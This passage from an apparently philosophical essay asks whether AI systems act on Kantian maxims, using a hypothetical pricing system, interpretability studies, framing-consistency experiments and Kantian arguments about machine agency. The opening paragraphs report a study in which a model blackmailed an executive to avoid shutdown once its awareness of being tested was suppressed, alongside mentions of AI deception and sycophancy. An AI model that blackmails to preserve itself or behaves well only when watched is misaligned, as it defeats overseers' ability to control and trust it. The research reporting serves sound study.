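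In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7 percent). The maxim "never blackmail" had fitted its original behavior perfectly, but the model had refrained partly because it recognized the test. Behavioral tests alone might not have uncovered this. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test wasn't its only reason.

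The third experiment implanted ethical concepts. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the conduct, and didn't ask for reflections in the later tests. In 27 cases, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions connected with ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25.

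In a second set of 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. Removing the same directions from the untrained model raised its score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase may be unrelated to what the training implanted.

Of these findings, the first set of cases comes closest to an internal maxim. The implanted states controlled most of the improvement in honesty, and training produced similar concepts and better conduct in quite different situations. But the results don't link the act to its end. The researchers removed "ethical", "honest", "truth" and many related words together, which doesn't show whether the model was honest for honesty's sake or to earn approval. The lens could hardly settle this, because it yields a list of words without their relations.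 The researchers acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three belong together. Likewise, a list containing "trust", "profit" and "fair price" wouldn't show which of these the merchant pursues as a means to the others.

### Several explanations of the same network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that better tools will eventually supply the missing relations and identify one maxim. It tests whether researchers' standards for explaining a network's behavior single out one explanation, using networks small enough to try every candidate.

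One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0. These methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so one would expect that examining the network would reveal which steps it takes.

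Méloux and colleagues tested two approaches that researchers use to explain networks, and neither gave a unique explanation of a small network trained to compute XOR. The first approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior by itself, and then interpret the circuit's units. They found many circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of each. The second approach is to start from a candidate algorithm and look for internal states that behave like its intermediate steps. Both of the algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, and each matched in several places.

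The usual test for such a match is an interchange intervention. Suppose the candidate algorithm first determines whether a customer could complain and then sets the price. The evaluator copies the supposed "could complain" state from a neighbor's sale into a tourist's and checks whether the network sets the price the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted price. An accuracy of 100 percent is not conclusive, because incompatible explanations of the XOR network achieved it.

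Internal evidence therefore also underdetermines the maxim. Interventions give the evaluator results that she couldn't get from ordinary sales, so they rule out some candidate maxims that behavior leaves open, but they don't guarantee that only one will remain.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The problem becomes much worse if researchers can define internal states however they like. A state seldom corresponds to a single unit, so they usually transform the activations *h* with a reversible mapping φ before looking for it. They then swap part of φ(*h*) between two runs and transform the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible mapping, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that every layer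 preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

These assumptions help explain the result. If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select activations that produce that output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

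Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their candidate algorithm first determined the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it perfectly matched language models of 31 to 410 million weights, even when the weights were still random. It also matched the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task.

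An evaluator who used such a mapping could "find" concern for reputation in a pricing network with random weights. The match would not be evidence that the network used the reputation algorithm, because it would succeed whether or not the network did.

### How to limit the explanations

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but can't perform much computation. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as expected if they detect something the model has learned. However, the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even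 they may learn part of the task.

Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the flexible mapping failed. An evaluator can fit her mapping on lamps and local customers and test it on carpets and tourists. She should also fit it to an untrained copy of the network, since a mapping that succeeds there too is probably performing the computation itself. If she has to use a more complicated mapping, she can report how accuracy changes with complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for balancing the two.

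This objection applies less to the Jacobian lens. Its mappings are linear, and the researchers computed them from general text before testing any particular hypothesis, so they could not fit the mappings to the answer they wanted. They had more freedom in the honesty experiment, where they chose the 176 directions from those that had increased most during training.

None of these safeguards guarantees a unique explanation, and Méloux and colleagues discuss whether one is necessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change it. This should satisfy an interpretationist, who wants nothing more from internals. Others may prefer stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. A realist needs something in between. Two equally good explanations can place the same reasoning in different parts of the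 network, because they attribute the same maxim, but they must agree about the maxim's end.

Suppose two explanations of the pricing network remain. In the first, the network predicts that a complaint would harm the shop's reputation, and this prediction lowers the price. In the second, the risk of a complaint lowers the price directly, and the network predicts the harm but doesn't use the prediction. The evaluator can raise the network's internal representation of the risk while holding the predicted harm at its original value. If the price falls as much as before, the prediction wasn't needed, and the network is responding to the risk of complaints without the goal of protecting the shop's reputation. If the price doesn't change, the risk affects it through the predicted harm, as the reputation maxim requires. The evaluator would then repeat the test with other goods and customers.

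## Checking whether choices hold together across framings

A framing is a way of presenting a choice that leaves the morally relevant facts unchanged. A maxim about sales has to cover the same sale under different framings, as well as sales of other goods to other customers. If a pricing system charges a child fairly for the sake of honesty, it should do so whether the request is in English or German. An evaluator can vary the wording, the order of the options, the language, the answer format or the role she assigns to the system, and measure how often the choice stays the same.

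### Random variation and dependence on the framing

A choice may change between framings only because the system chooses partly at random. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of a fair price under two framings. If the evaluator runs the sale once under each, both prices will be fair or both inflated with probability

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>).

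For a system that charges fairly 70 percent of the time under both framings, two runs under different framings match 58 percent of the time. For one that charges fairly 100 percent of the time under one framing and 40 percent under the other, they match 40 percent of the time. To interpret these figures, the evaluator also needs to know how often two runs under the same framing match, which is 58 percent for the first system and, averaged over the two framings, 76 percent for the second. The same-framing rate minus the different-framing rate always equals (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates of fair charging under the two framings. This difference therefore measures dependence on the framing separately from chance, and it is 0 for the first system and 0.36 for the second.

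Some researchers remove the randomness by making the model always produce its most probable token. But then a framing that lowers the probability of a fair price from 51 to 49 percent looks as serious as one that lowers it from 99 to 1.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. Four models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models favored doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In dilemmas taken from Reddit, this yes–no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points for people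 and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media. Llama 3.1 showed both biases after its developer had tuned it as a chatbot, but not before.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of cases for *OMIT the Action* to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should tell him to do it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver stops him, and the question is whether the driver should. A model that favors putting the deer down should answer yes and then no. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive and in pain in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second, which fits a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome.

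| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered no to both less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often of the eight models tested, but it often answered yes to both. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played different kinds of moral philosopher. On these cases the eight models answered no to both about 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent on a random sample of the full pool.

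Answering no to both can reflect a consistent maxim rather than a bias. Many moral philosophers hold that causing an outcome differs morally from letting it happen, and the two versions differ in this respect. Someone whose maxim is to leave matters of life and death alone unless she is certain would answer no both times. The evaluator therefore has to decide which facts are morally relevant before she can treat a difference as only one of framing, and the answer may depend on the candidate maxim.

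A bias toward a particular word is a clearer case, since no plausible maxim is about the word "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) studied this bias in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The usual test is to ask the model whether it approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. If the answers conflict, the cause may be a preference for the word itself, for its position in the prompt, or for affirming whatever the question proposes. To separate these causes, Huang reversed the printed order and also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

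Huang measured the bias as the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the probability when "no" means endorsing it. The difference ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the form of the question has no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, it was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, though some of this model's answers could not be scored. For GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, it was only −0.08, so the model would have passed the usual test. With neutral labels, however, the model had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming, which more reasoning reduced to 0.22.

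Such biases can coexist with a stable view. Huang also had the models rate each course on numerical scales and state their decisions in free text, which other models then classified. The decisions and the ratings agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. The form of the question mattered most where a model rated the two courses almost equally. Huang describes this by giving the probability of endorsement under the two forms as

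σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*).

Here θ is the model's rated preference for one course over the other, from −1 to 1, *m* is how strongly the form shifts the answer, *s* sets how gradually the answer changes with the preference, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, a tied dilemma gets 73 percent endorsement under one form and 27 percent under the other. At θ = 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 percent. A model can therefore show a large framing effect in a close dilemma and still hold a firm principle in other cases. A large effect is more serious in an easy case, and whether to overcharge a child should be easy for an honest system.

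### Coherent rankings and changeable answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistency. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 percent. They also fitted utilities to each model's choices, assigning each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

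Mazeika and colleagues compared many outcomes using one question format, whereas Huang kept the dilemmas fixed and varied the format. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other. The Mazeika study also presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' answers depend on the format of the question. They gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries.

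Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a four-point scale that forced it to express a preference, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how the question is asked. But a steady ranking under forced choice is still a fact about the model, and it matters if the system will have to decide whom to help first. The ranking doesn't establish that the model acts on a maxim of valuing some lives above others. A merchant who has to say which customer he would serve last may always name the same one without treating her worse. An answer of "no preference" may also be misleading, since training could have taught the model to give it.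 The evaluator should therefore use the format closest to the choices the system will make.

### A split in the pricing system's sales

In the 20 sales where the shop's reputation was not at risk, the pricing system charged the fair price in 14 and an inflated price in 6. Suppose every customer was a child, but the request said so in only ten of the sales, and in the other ten the age appeared only in a field in the customer's account.

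| How the system learned the age | Fair price | Inflated price |
|---|---|---|
| The request says "child" | 10 | 0 |
| Only the account field gives the age | 4 | 6 |

If the wording made no difference, the six inflated prices would be equally likely to fall on any six of the 20 sales. There are 38,760 ways to choose six sales from 20, and in 210 of them all six come from the account-field group. The exact one-sided probability of so uneven a split is therefore 210/38,760, or about 0.005. ("One-sided" means that it counts only splits in this direction.)

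This figure overstates the evidence because the evaluator noticed the split while looking for something the six sales had in common. If she had checked 20 unrelated features, each dividing the sales into two groups of ten, the chance of finding at least one split like this would have been about 10 percent. She should test the wording on new sales, writing each request both ways and changing nothing else. If the price is higher with the account field in nine pairs and the same in the rest, the one-sided probability is 1/2<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.002. This figure doesn't have the same problem, because she chose the feature before running the test.

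### No maxim, several, or one unevenly applied

If the split holds up, the evaluator has to consider explanations beyond the obvious one, that the system sometimes overlooks the account field. Overlooking the field can't by itself reconcile the split with the honesty maxim. An honest merchant charges everyone the same fair price, so failing to notice a customer's age gives him no reason to overcharge.

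The system may have no maxim here. It may have learned from its training text to associate the word "child" with gentle treatment, so that the word alone makes a fair price more likely.

Alternatively, the system may have several local maxims that govern different contexts and none that governs all of them, a condition called fragmentation. For example, it might act to protect children when a request reads like a story about a child, and to protect the shop's reputation when the request reads like a database record. Function vectors differ with the format of a question, which makes it more plausible that a network could work this way.

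The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a related kind of fragmentation in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021). Someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" may immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. She has the information for one purpose but not for the other, so Elga and Rayo represent a person's information with a table that lists what is available to her in each situation. Their account is about information, so applying it to principles extends it. It also suggests another explanation of the sales. The system may have a single maxim, never to take advantage of a child, but apply it unevenly because it can give the customer's age when asked and yet doesn't use it when setting the price.

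The explanations predict different results when the evaluator changes one thing in an account-field sale that had an inflated price:

| Change | Word association | Local maxims | One maxim, unevenly applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is an adult with the surname Child | Price falls | No change | No change |
| The customer can now complain | No change | Price falls | No change |
| The system writes down the customer's age before it sets the price | No change | No change | Price falls |

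The middle row tests only for a local maxim about reputation, and other local maxims would need their own tests. The last row is also less conclusive than it looks, because writing "8 years old" might trigger the same association as writing "child". The evaluator could check this by having the system write "the shop is 8 years old" instead.

Lee and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to state the relevant moral principle before answering. On average, the models then answered no to both versions less often and favored the same outcome in both more often. When the models were instead asked to imagine the reversed case, the bias got worse. Stating a principle can evidently make choices more uniform, but the principle is then part of the text the model is continuing, so the improvement doesn't show that the principle governed the model's choices before.

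The same problem arises with people. A merchant may be honest with children and dishonest with account holders. On Mandle's reading of Kant, a person's maxims are ranked under a supreme maxim, which puts either morality or self-love first. A merchant who is honest only where it costs him little may therefore be acting on one principle throughout, to be honest as long as it is profitable. An evaluator who finds two local maxims should look for a more general one that would lead to both.

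Kant thought that there must always be a supreme maxim above the others. In the first part of the *Religion*, he denies that a person can be morally good in some respects and evil in others. He reasons that the moral law is a single law that holds everywhere, so someone who made it her supreme maxim would have to follow it everywhere. His argument concerns a free agent who has taken a stand on morality as a whole. Learning to set prices doesn't guarantee that a network has a supreme maxim, so it may have two maxims with nothing above them.

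A person can also hold a good maxim too weakly to keep it when tempted, which Kant calls frailty. If the pricing system held its maxim this weakly, it should overcharge more often when overcharging brings in 50 coins than when it brings in 2. The evaluator can test this by varying the gain. If the wording still changes the system's choices when the gain is equal, weak commitment doesn't explain the split.

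### Weights, character or conversation

How much consistency to expect depends on what the maxim is attributed to. It can be attributed to the weights, to the character that the instructions assign (such as a helpful shop assistant), or to a single conversation. If the maxim belongs to the character, a choice that changes with the assigned role is no evidence against it, just as an actor is not inconsistent for playing an honest merchant one night and a swindler the next.

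Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role changed which of two letters a model favored, though the researchers had expected it to make no difference. For some cultural traits, changing the role had a much larger effect than changing the number of points on the rating scale. Some of this may be because the models played their roles well, since an applicant and an employer can reasonably want different things from a letter.

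Assigning a model a character also doesn't determine how it will choose. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With one published prompt, the difference between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the difference between countries. With an optimized prompt, it was still almost twice as large. So an evaluator who assigns the role of an honest merchant can't assume that the character will act on the honest merchant's maxim. The language of the prompt may matter too. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that the same model's choices in self-driving car dilemmas varied between languages.

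A maxim might last for only one conversation. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player has the model generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. A pricing system could likewise settle on a way of treating customers by accident, because its first price becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. If it charged fairly throughout seven conversations and unfairly throughout three others of the same length, it would be consistent within each conversation, but its overall rate of fair pricing would be 70 percent.

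To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs several sales in each conversation, several conversations under each role, and several roles. A choice that stays the same across roles suggests a maxim in the weights. If the choice changes with the role but holds across conversations, the maxim belongs to the character. If it holds only within a conversation, the maxim belongs only to that conversation. A developer who sells the model to many shops needs to know whether the maxim is in the weights, but a shop owner who always uses the same instructions needs to know only how the system behaves under them.

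### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also train a model to pass such checks. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, whereas their method also scores how the answers to related inputs fit together. A consistency function φ gives 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't. In one version, training maximizes

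*L*(θ) + λ × (the average of φ),

where *L* is the ordinary training objective, θ now stands for the weights, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For the pricing system, the related inputs would be the two wordings of a sale, and φ would be 0 whenever the prices matched.

Two inflated prices match as well as two fair ones, so the consistency term doesn't favor fairness. In a simplified case where training adjusts *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> directly to make matches more frequent, the system's choices under each wording would shift toward the price that is more common under the other. A system that charges fairly 100 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under the other would end up charging everyone fairly. One that starts at 60 and 0 percent would end up overcharging everyone. Real training is less predictable because it changes weights rather than two separate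 probabilities, but there is no reason to expect it to lead to fair pricing. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistent by giving unhelpful answers, and they recommend combining the consistency term with ordinary objectives. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built to study the problem.

Whether the training would reveal a maxim or create one depends partly on which answers it changes. Pres and colleagues distinguish self-description, which changes what a model says about itself to match its behavior, from self-alignment, which changes the behavior to match what the model says. Suppose the pricing system says that it charges everyone a fair price. After successful self-description training, it would say that it charges fairly when the request mentions a child and less than half the time otherwise. This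 would reveal something about how the system already behaved, though not whether a maxim explains that behavior. Self-alignment training would instead change the prices to make the original statement true. If a maxim resulted, the training would have created it, or at least extended it to sales it did not govern before.

Pres and colleagues say that consistency training doesn't have to teach a model new behaviors, only constrain those it can already produce. But the pricing system could already charge children either fair or inflated prices, and the maxim was supposed to explain which it chose. The strongest evidence that training reveals a maxim would come from a system that was trained on only a few lamp sales in two wordings and then charged fairly for carpets in a third. This would suggest that one mechanism already covered all these sales and needed only a small correction. It would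 not identify the maxim's end, because a system that had learned to charge the list price might generalize in the same way.

Consistency training also weakens the framing check as evidence, because it rewards the system for making matching choices under the trained wordings. An evaluator who receives a system trained this way should find out which framings the developer used and test the system on different ones. If the developer has kept a copy from before the training, she should run the same tests on that copy too.

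## Whether a maxim must have been adopted on reflection

Suppose the pricing system passes every consistency check, charging the fair price in all framings, for carpets as well as lamps, and to customers who could never complain. One principle, including its end, explains everything the system does. A Kantian may still deny that this principle is the system's maxim. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of a law. The moon, for example, follows a law in its orbit but doesn't act on it. The system may likewise conform to the principle without having adopted it, that is, without taking it as its own reason for acting.

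### The incorporation thesis

Kant's main statement about adoption is in the *Religion* (6:23–24), where he says that an incentive can move a free agent to act only if the agent has taken it up into his maxim, making it a general rule for his own conduct. Henry Allison named this the incorporation thesis. Favaretto (2023), in *What Is It to Incorporate an Incentive into a Maxim?*, explains that it rules out the view that an agent's strongest desire determines what he does. On that view, a merchant who wants two extra coins but fears gossip is moved by whichever feeling is stronger. According to the thesis, neither feeling moves him until he takes it up into his maxim, for instance by making it his rule to protect his business.

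Allison defends the thesis from the agent's own point of view. He argues that I can't think of myself as freely setting ends without assuming that I can decide which of my inclinations to act on. Favaretto reports Tamar Schapiro's objection that this shows only that I *can* decide whether to act on an inclination, while the thesis says that I must decide before the inclination can move me. The argument also helps an outside observer little, since it concerns what a person has to assume about herself when she deliberates.

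Kant never says what it is to take up an incentive. Favaretto suggests that it is forming an interest, which Kant defines as an incentive that reason represents to the agent. Kant says that only rational beings take an interest in things, while other creatures merely feel impulses. Favaretto argues that taking an interest involves adopting a maxim, because nobody can take an interest without setting an end, or set an end without adopting a maxim.

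The agent need not be aware of this. Kant thought that people have many "obscure" representations, which they can discover only by inference. Someone who looks at the Milky Way with the naked eye sees a band of light and no separate stars, but Kant says the observer must somehow represent the stars, because the band consists of them. Favaretto concludes that an agent can take up an incentive after evaluating it, while aware of it but without evaluating it, or without noticing it. She treats evaluating the incentive first as an ideal that people often fall short of.

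Some scholars narrow the thesis, which bears on the dispute over whether every action has a maxim. Favaretto cites Sven Nyholm, who denies that Kant's remark covers every choice, and Patrick Frierson, who thinks people sometimes act directly from instinct, without any principle.

### Conformity, capacity and endorsement

Someone who asks whether a system has adopted a principle may have any of three requirements in mind. Each includes the one before it.

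| Requirement | What it demands of an honest merchant |
|---|---|
| Conformity | His choices fit the principle of honesty, and would still fit it in other circumstances |
| Capacity | He can also reflect on the principle and revise it, and his conduct would follow the revision |
| Endorsement | He has also judged that the principle gives him good reason to act |

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), is the best-known defender of the view that a reflective mind has to endorse a desire before it can act on it. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Reflective deliberation*, she describes feeling a powerful impulse to act, backing up from it, and asking whether the desire is really a reason. Mandle requires only the capacity for such reflection, whether or not the agent uses it on a given occasion. On his account, even a person's most general maxim is made up of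 all her actions over a lifetime, so an observer shouldn't expect to find a moment when she adopted it.

If endorsement means a separate act of reflection each time, requiring it would exclude too much. A grocer who decided years ago not to cheat children, and now charges them fairly out of habit, would not be acting on a maxim. Korsgaard's defenders can answer that he endorses his habit by going along with it when he could have stopped to question it. This is reasonable, but it makes endorsement depend mostly on the capacity to stop and question, which is close to Mandle's view.

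Thomas Nagel raises a different difficulty in *Universality and the Reflective Self*. He asks why a self that reflects must decide at all whether to grant or withhold its endorsement. The question applies to machines too. A system might detect that the risk of a complaint affects its prices and record this as one more fact, like the number of lamps in stock, without taking any position on that influence.

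### The case that machines cannot adopt a maxim

Several Kantians argue that machines lack something that moral agency requires. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argue that machines lack freedom. Dieter Schönecker argues in his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022) that they lack feeling. According to Bojanowski, in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, they lack consciousness of the moral law. These writers disagree about whether a better machine could have what present ones lack.

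| Author | What is lacking | In which machines |
|---|---|---|
| Manna and Nath | Free will and the power to choose otherwise | All that work deterministically |
| Fedotova | Autonomy, and with it moral understanding and a sense of duty | All, including a hypothetical "strong AI" |
| Schönecker | The feeling of respect for the moral law | Present ones, because they feel nothing, and perhaps all |
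| Bojanowski | Consciousness of the moral law | Deep neural networks (he sets artificial general intelligence aside) |

According to Manna and Nath, AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives, which are commands that hold only for the sake of some further goal. Programmers choose these commands to please users, so, on this view, the system's conduct can accord with duty but never come from duty. Manna and Nath compare the system to Kant's prudent merchant. But the merchant does have a maxim, which is to protect his business, so the comparison counts against machine maxims only if the machine's commands, unlike the merchant's principle, are not its own. That is plausible for a hand-written program but less clear for a trained network, in which nobody wrote the rule it acts on.

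Manna and Nath's appeal to determinism doesn't settle the matter either. Adding randomness to a network wouldn't make it free, since drawing a random number isn't choosing. But Kant thought that everything a merchant does, considered as an event in nature, also follows from earlier causes. He called the merchant free because a person can also be considered as a rational being outside the natural order. Manna and Nath would need a reason other than determinism to deny that a machine can be considered this way too.

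Fedotova holds that a machine belongs entirely to the natural world and carries out purposes that people gave it. She regards any unexpected behavior as an error for people to correct, not a sign of a will. She cites Kant's remark that if God were the ultimate cause of a person's actions, the person would be a puppet or an automaton, like the mechanical figures Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. On this view, even an automaton that could think would only seem to be free, because someone else would be the ultimate cause of its movements.

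Her argument extends to any future machine, since people would have to build in its moral capacities for their own purposes. But on her own reading of Kant, God makes human beings without causing what they do, so having a maker doesn't by itself rule out freedom. The argument therefore relies on her claim that machines belong only to nature, which no experiment could confirm or refute. She also worries that if people had to learn to recognize moral situations, as Barbara Herman thinks they do, their wills would be under outside influence. A standard of independence that casts doubt on an ordinary upbringing is too strict to separate people from machines.

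Schönecker accepts that a computer might apply a version of the universal law test and reach correct verdicts. He thinks it would miss the fact that the verdicts are binding. His argument has five steps:

1. For imperfect beings like us, the moral law is a command.
2. We grasp that it binds us through a feeling, respect for the law.
3. Nobody can know what a feeling is like from physical facts alone. (Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary knows all the science of color, but still learns something when she first sees red.)
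4. Computers have no feelings.
5. Therefore no computer understands the moral law as a command, and none can act from duty.

Schönecker defends the fourth step only as very probable. He admits that if minds once developed out of matter, a computer might come to have one too, though he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. Elsewhere in the chapter he makes the stronger claim that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect has its source in reason and reason is not part of nature. If that is true, his conclusion does not depend on whether machines ever come to have feelings.

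Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only maxims of duty. A merchant who protects his reputation doesn't need to feel respect for the moral law. To rule out the reputation maxim too, Schönecker needs his separate claim that a computer has no will because its states are not about anything. That claim depends on what it takes for an internal state to represent something, which is disputed. He also says that God has a will but no feeling of respect, so by his own account an agent can have a will without that feeling.

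Bojanowski is stricter than Manna and Nath, because he denies that networks can act even in accordance with duty. He argues that people who break the moral law are still conscious of breaking it, whereas a network has only statistical patterns that stand in for moral considerations. He compares the network to Pavlov's dog, conditioned to do what its trainers approve of. The comparison fits much training, but training by correlation doesn't determine what the finished network represents. Bojanowski's argument depends on whether a network could be conscious of a law, which is harder to settle.

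### Maxims without moral agency

Sanwoolu (2025) agrees with these critics that AI systems are not moral agents, but argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that they can still form and test maxims, and that this is enough to align them with human values. A child who tells the truth because her parents do is acting well, although she doesn't yet understand why honesty matters. Similarly, Sanwoolu proposes treating AI systems as "morally constrained" rather than morally accountable. They would simulate acting on maxims, without acting from duty.

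She then considers an objection from Jonathan Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that we can use Kant's test to judge a maxim but not to decide which facts belong in it. Suppose someone promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Kantians answer that the agent notices the duress through practical judgment and revises her maxim of keeping promises to allow for it. Since machines have no practical judgment, Sanwoolu looks for something in them that does the same job, and finds it in the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

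A transformer uses a mechanism called self-attention. For each token *i*, the network computes a new vector

*z*<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>i2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *v*<sub>j</sub> carries information from token *j* and the weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> determines how much of it token *i* receives. The weights depend on the text, so the network can treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu argues that placing a word under the right meaning resembles what judgment does when it places a particular case under a general rule.

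This shows that transformers are sensitive to context, but not that they hold principles. A pricing system that cheats untraceable customers needs attention to identify them, just as an honest one needs it to work out what the lamp is worth. A network with random weights also computes attention. The mechanism is therefore equally compatible with honesty, with concern for reputation and with no maxim at all. The analogy also concerns the wrong kind of judgment, because working out what "lies" means is a theoretical task. As *Reflections of Reason* (2023) points out, theoretical judgment places a given object under a concept, whereas practical judgment starts from a principle and brings about something that doesn't yet exist.

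Sanwoolu also tested Google's Gemini. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked what his maxim was and whether it could be universalized. Gemini answered that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and that this maxim could not be universalized. When she asked for other possibilities, it gave three more. In one, Harry couldn't afford a better oven. In another, he would use this oven once and work toward a more sustainable solution. Sanwoolu takes Gemini's attention to what Harry could afford as a simulation of moral sensitivity. She also notes that Gemini reasoned partly about consequences, which is not how Kant's test works.

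The experiment shows that Gemini can write candidate maxims for someone else's act. Gemini couldn't have identified Harry's actual maxim, because nothing in the question distinguished the four candidates. Gemini also had no action to take in the case, so its answers aren't evidence of a principle on which it acts. Sanwoolu herself calls what she observed "at best, a simulation".

The case of Toby could provide a better test. An evaluator would put a system in charge of payments and tell it that the firm keeps its promises. If the system holds that principle in the form Sanwoolu describes, it should stop the payment on learning of the duress, but not on learning that Toby is rude or that the payment has become inconvenient. A system that is only sensitive to context might stop the payment in all three cases. Passing the test would be evidence that the system conforms to a principle, which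 may be all that Sanwoolu's proposal requires.

### Reciting a principle and revising it

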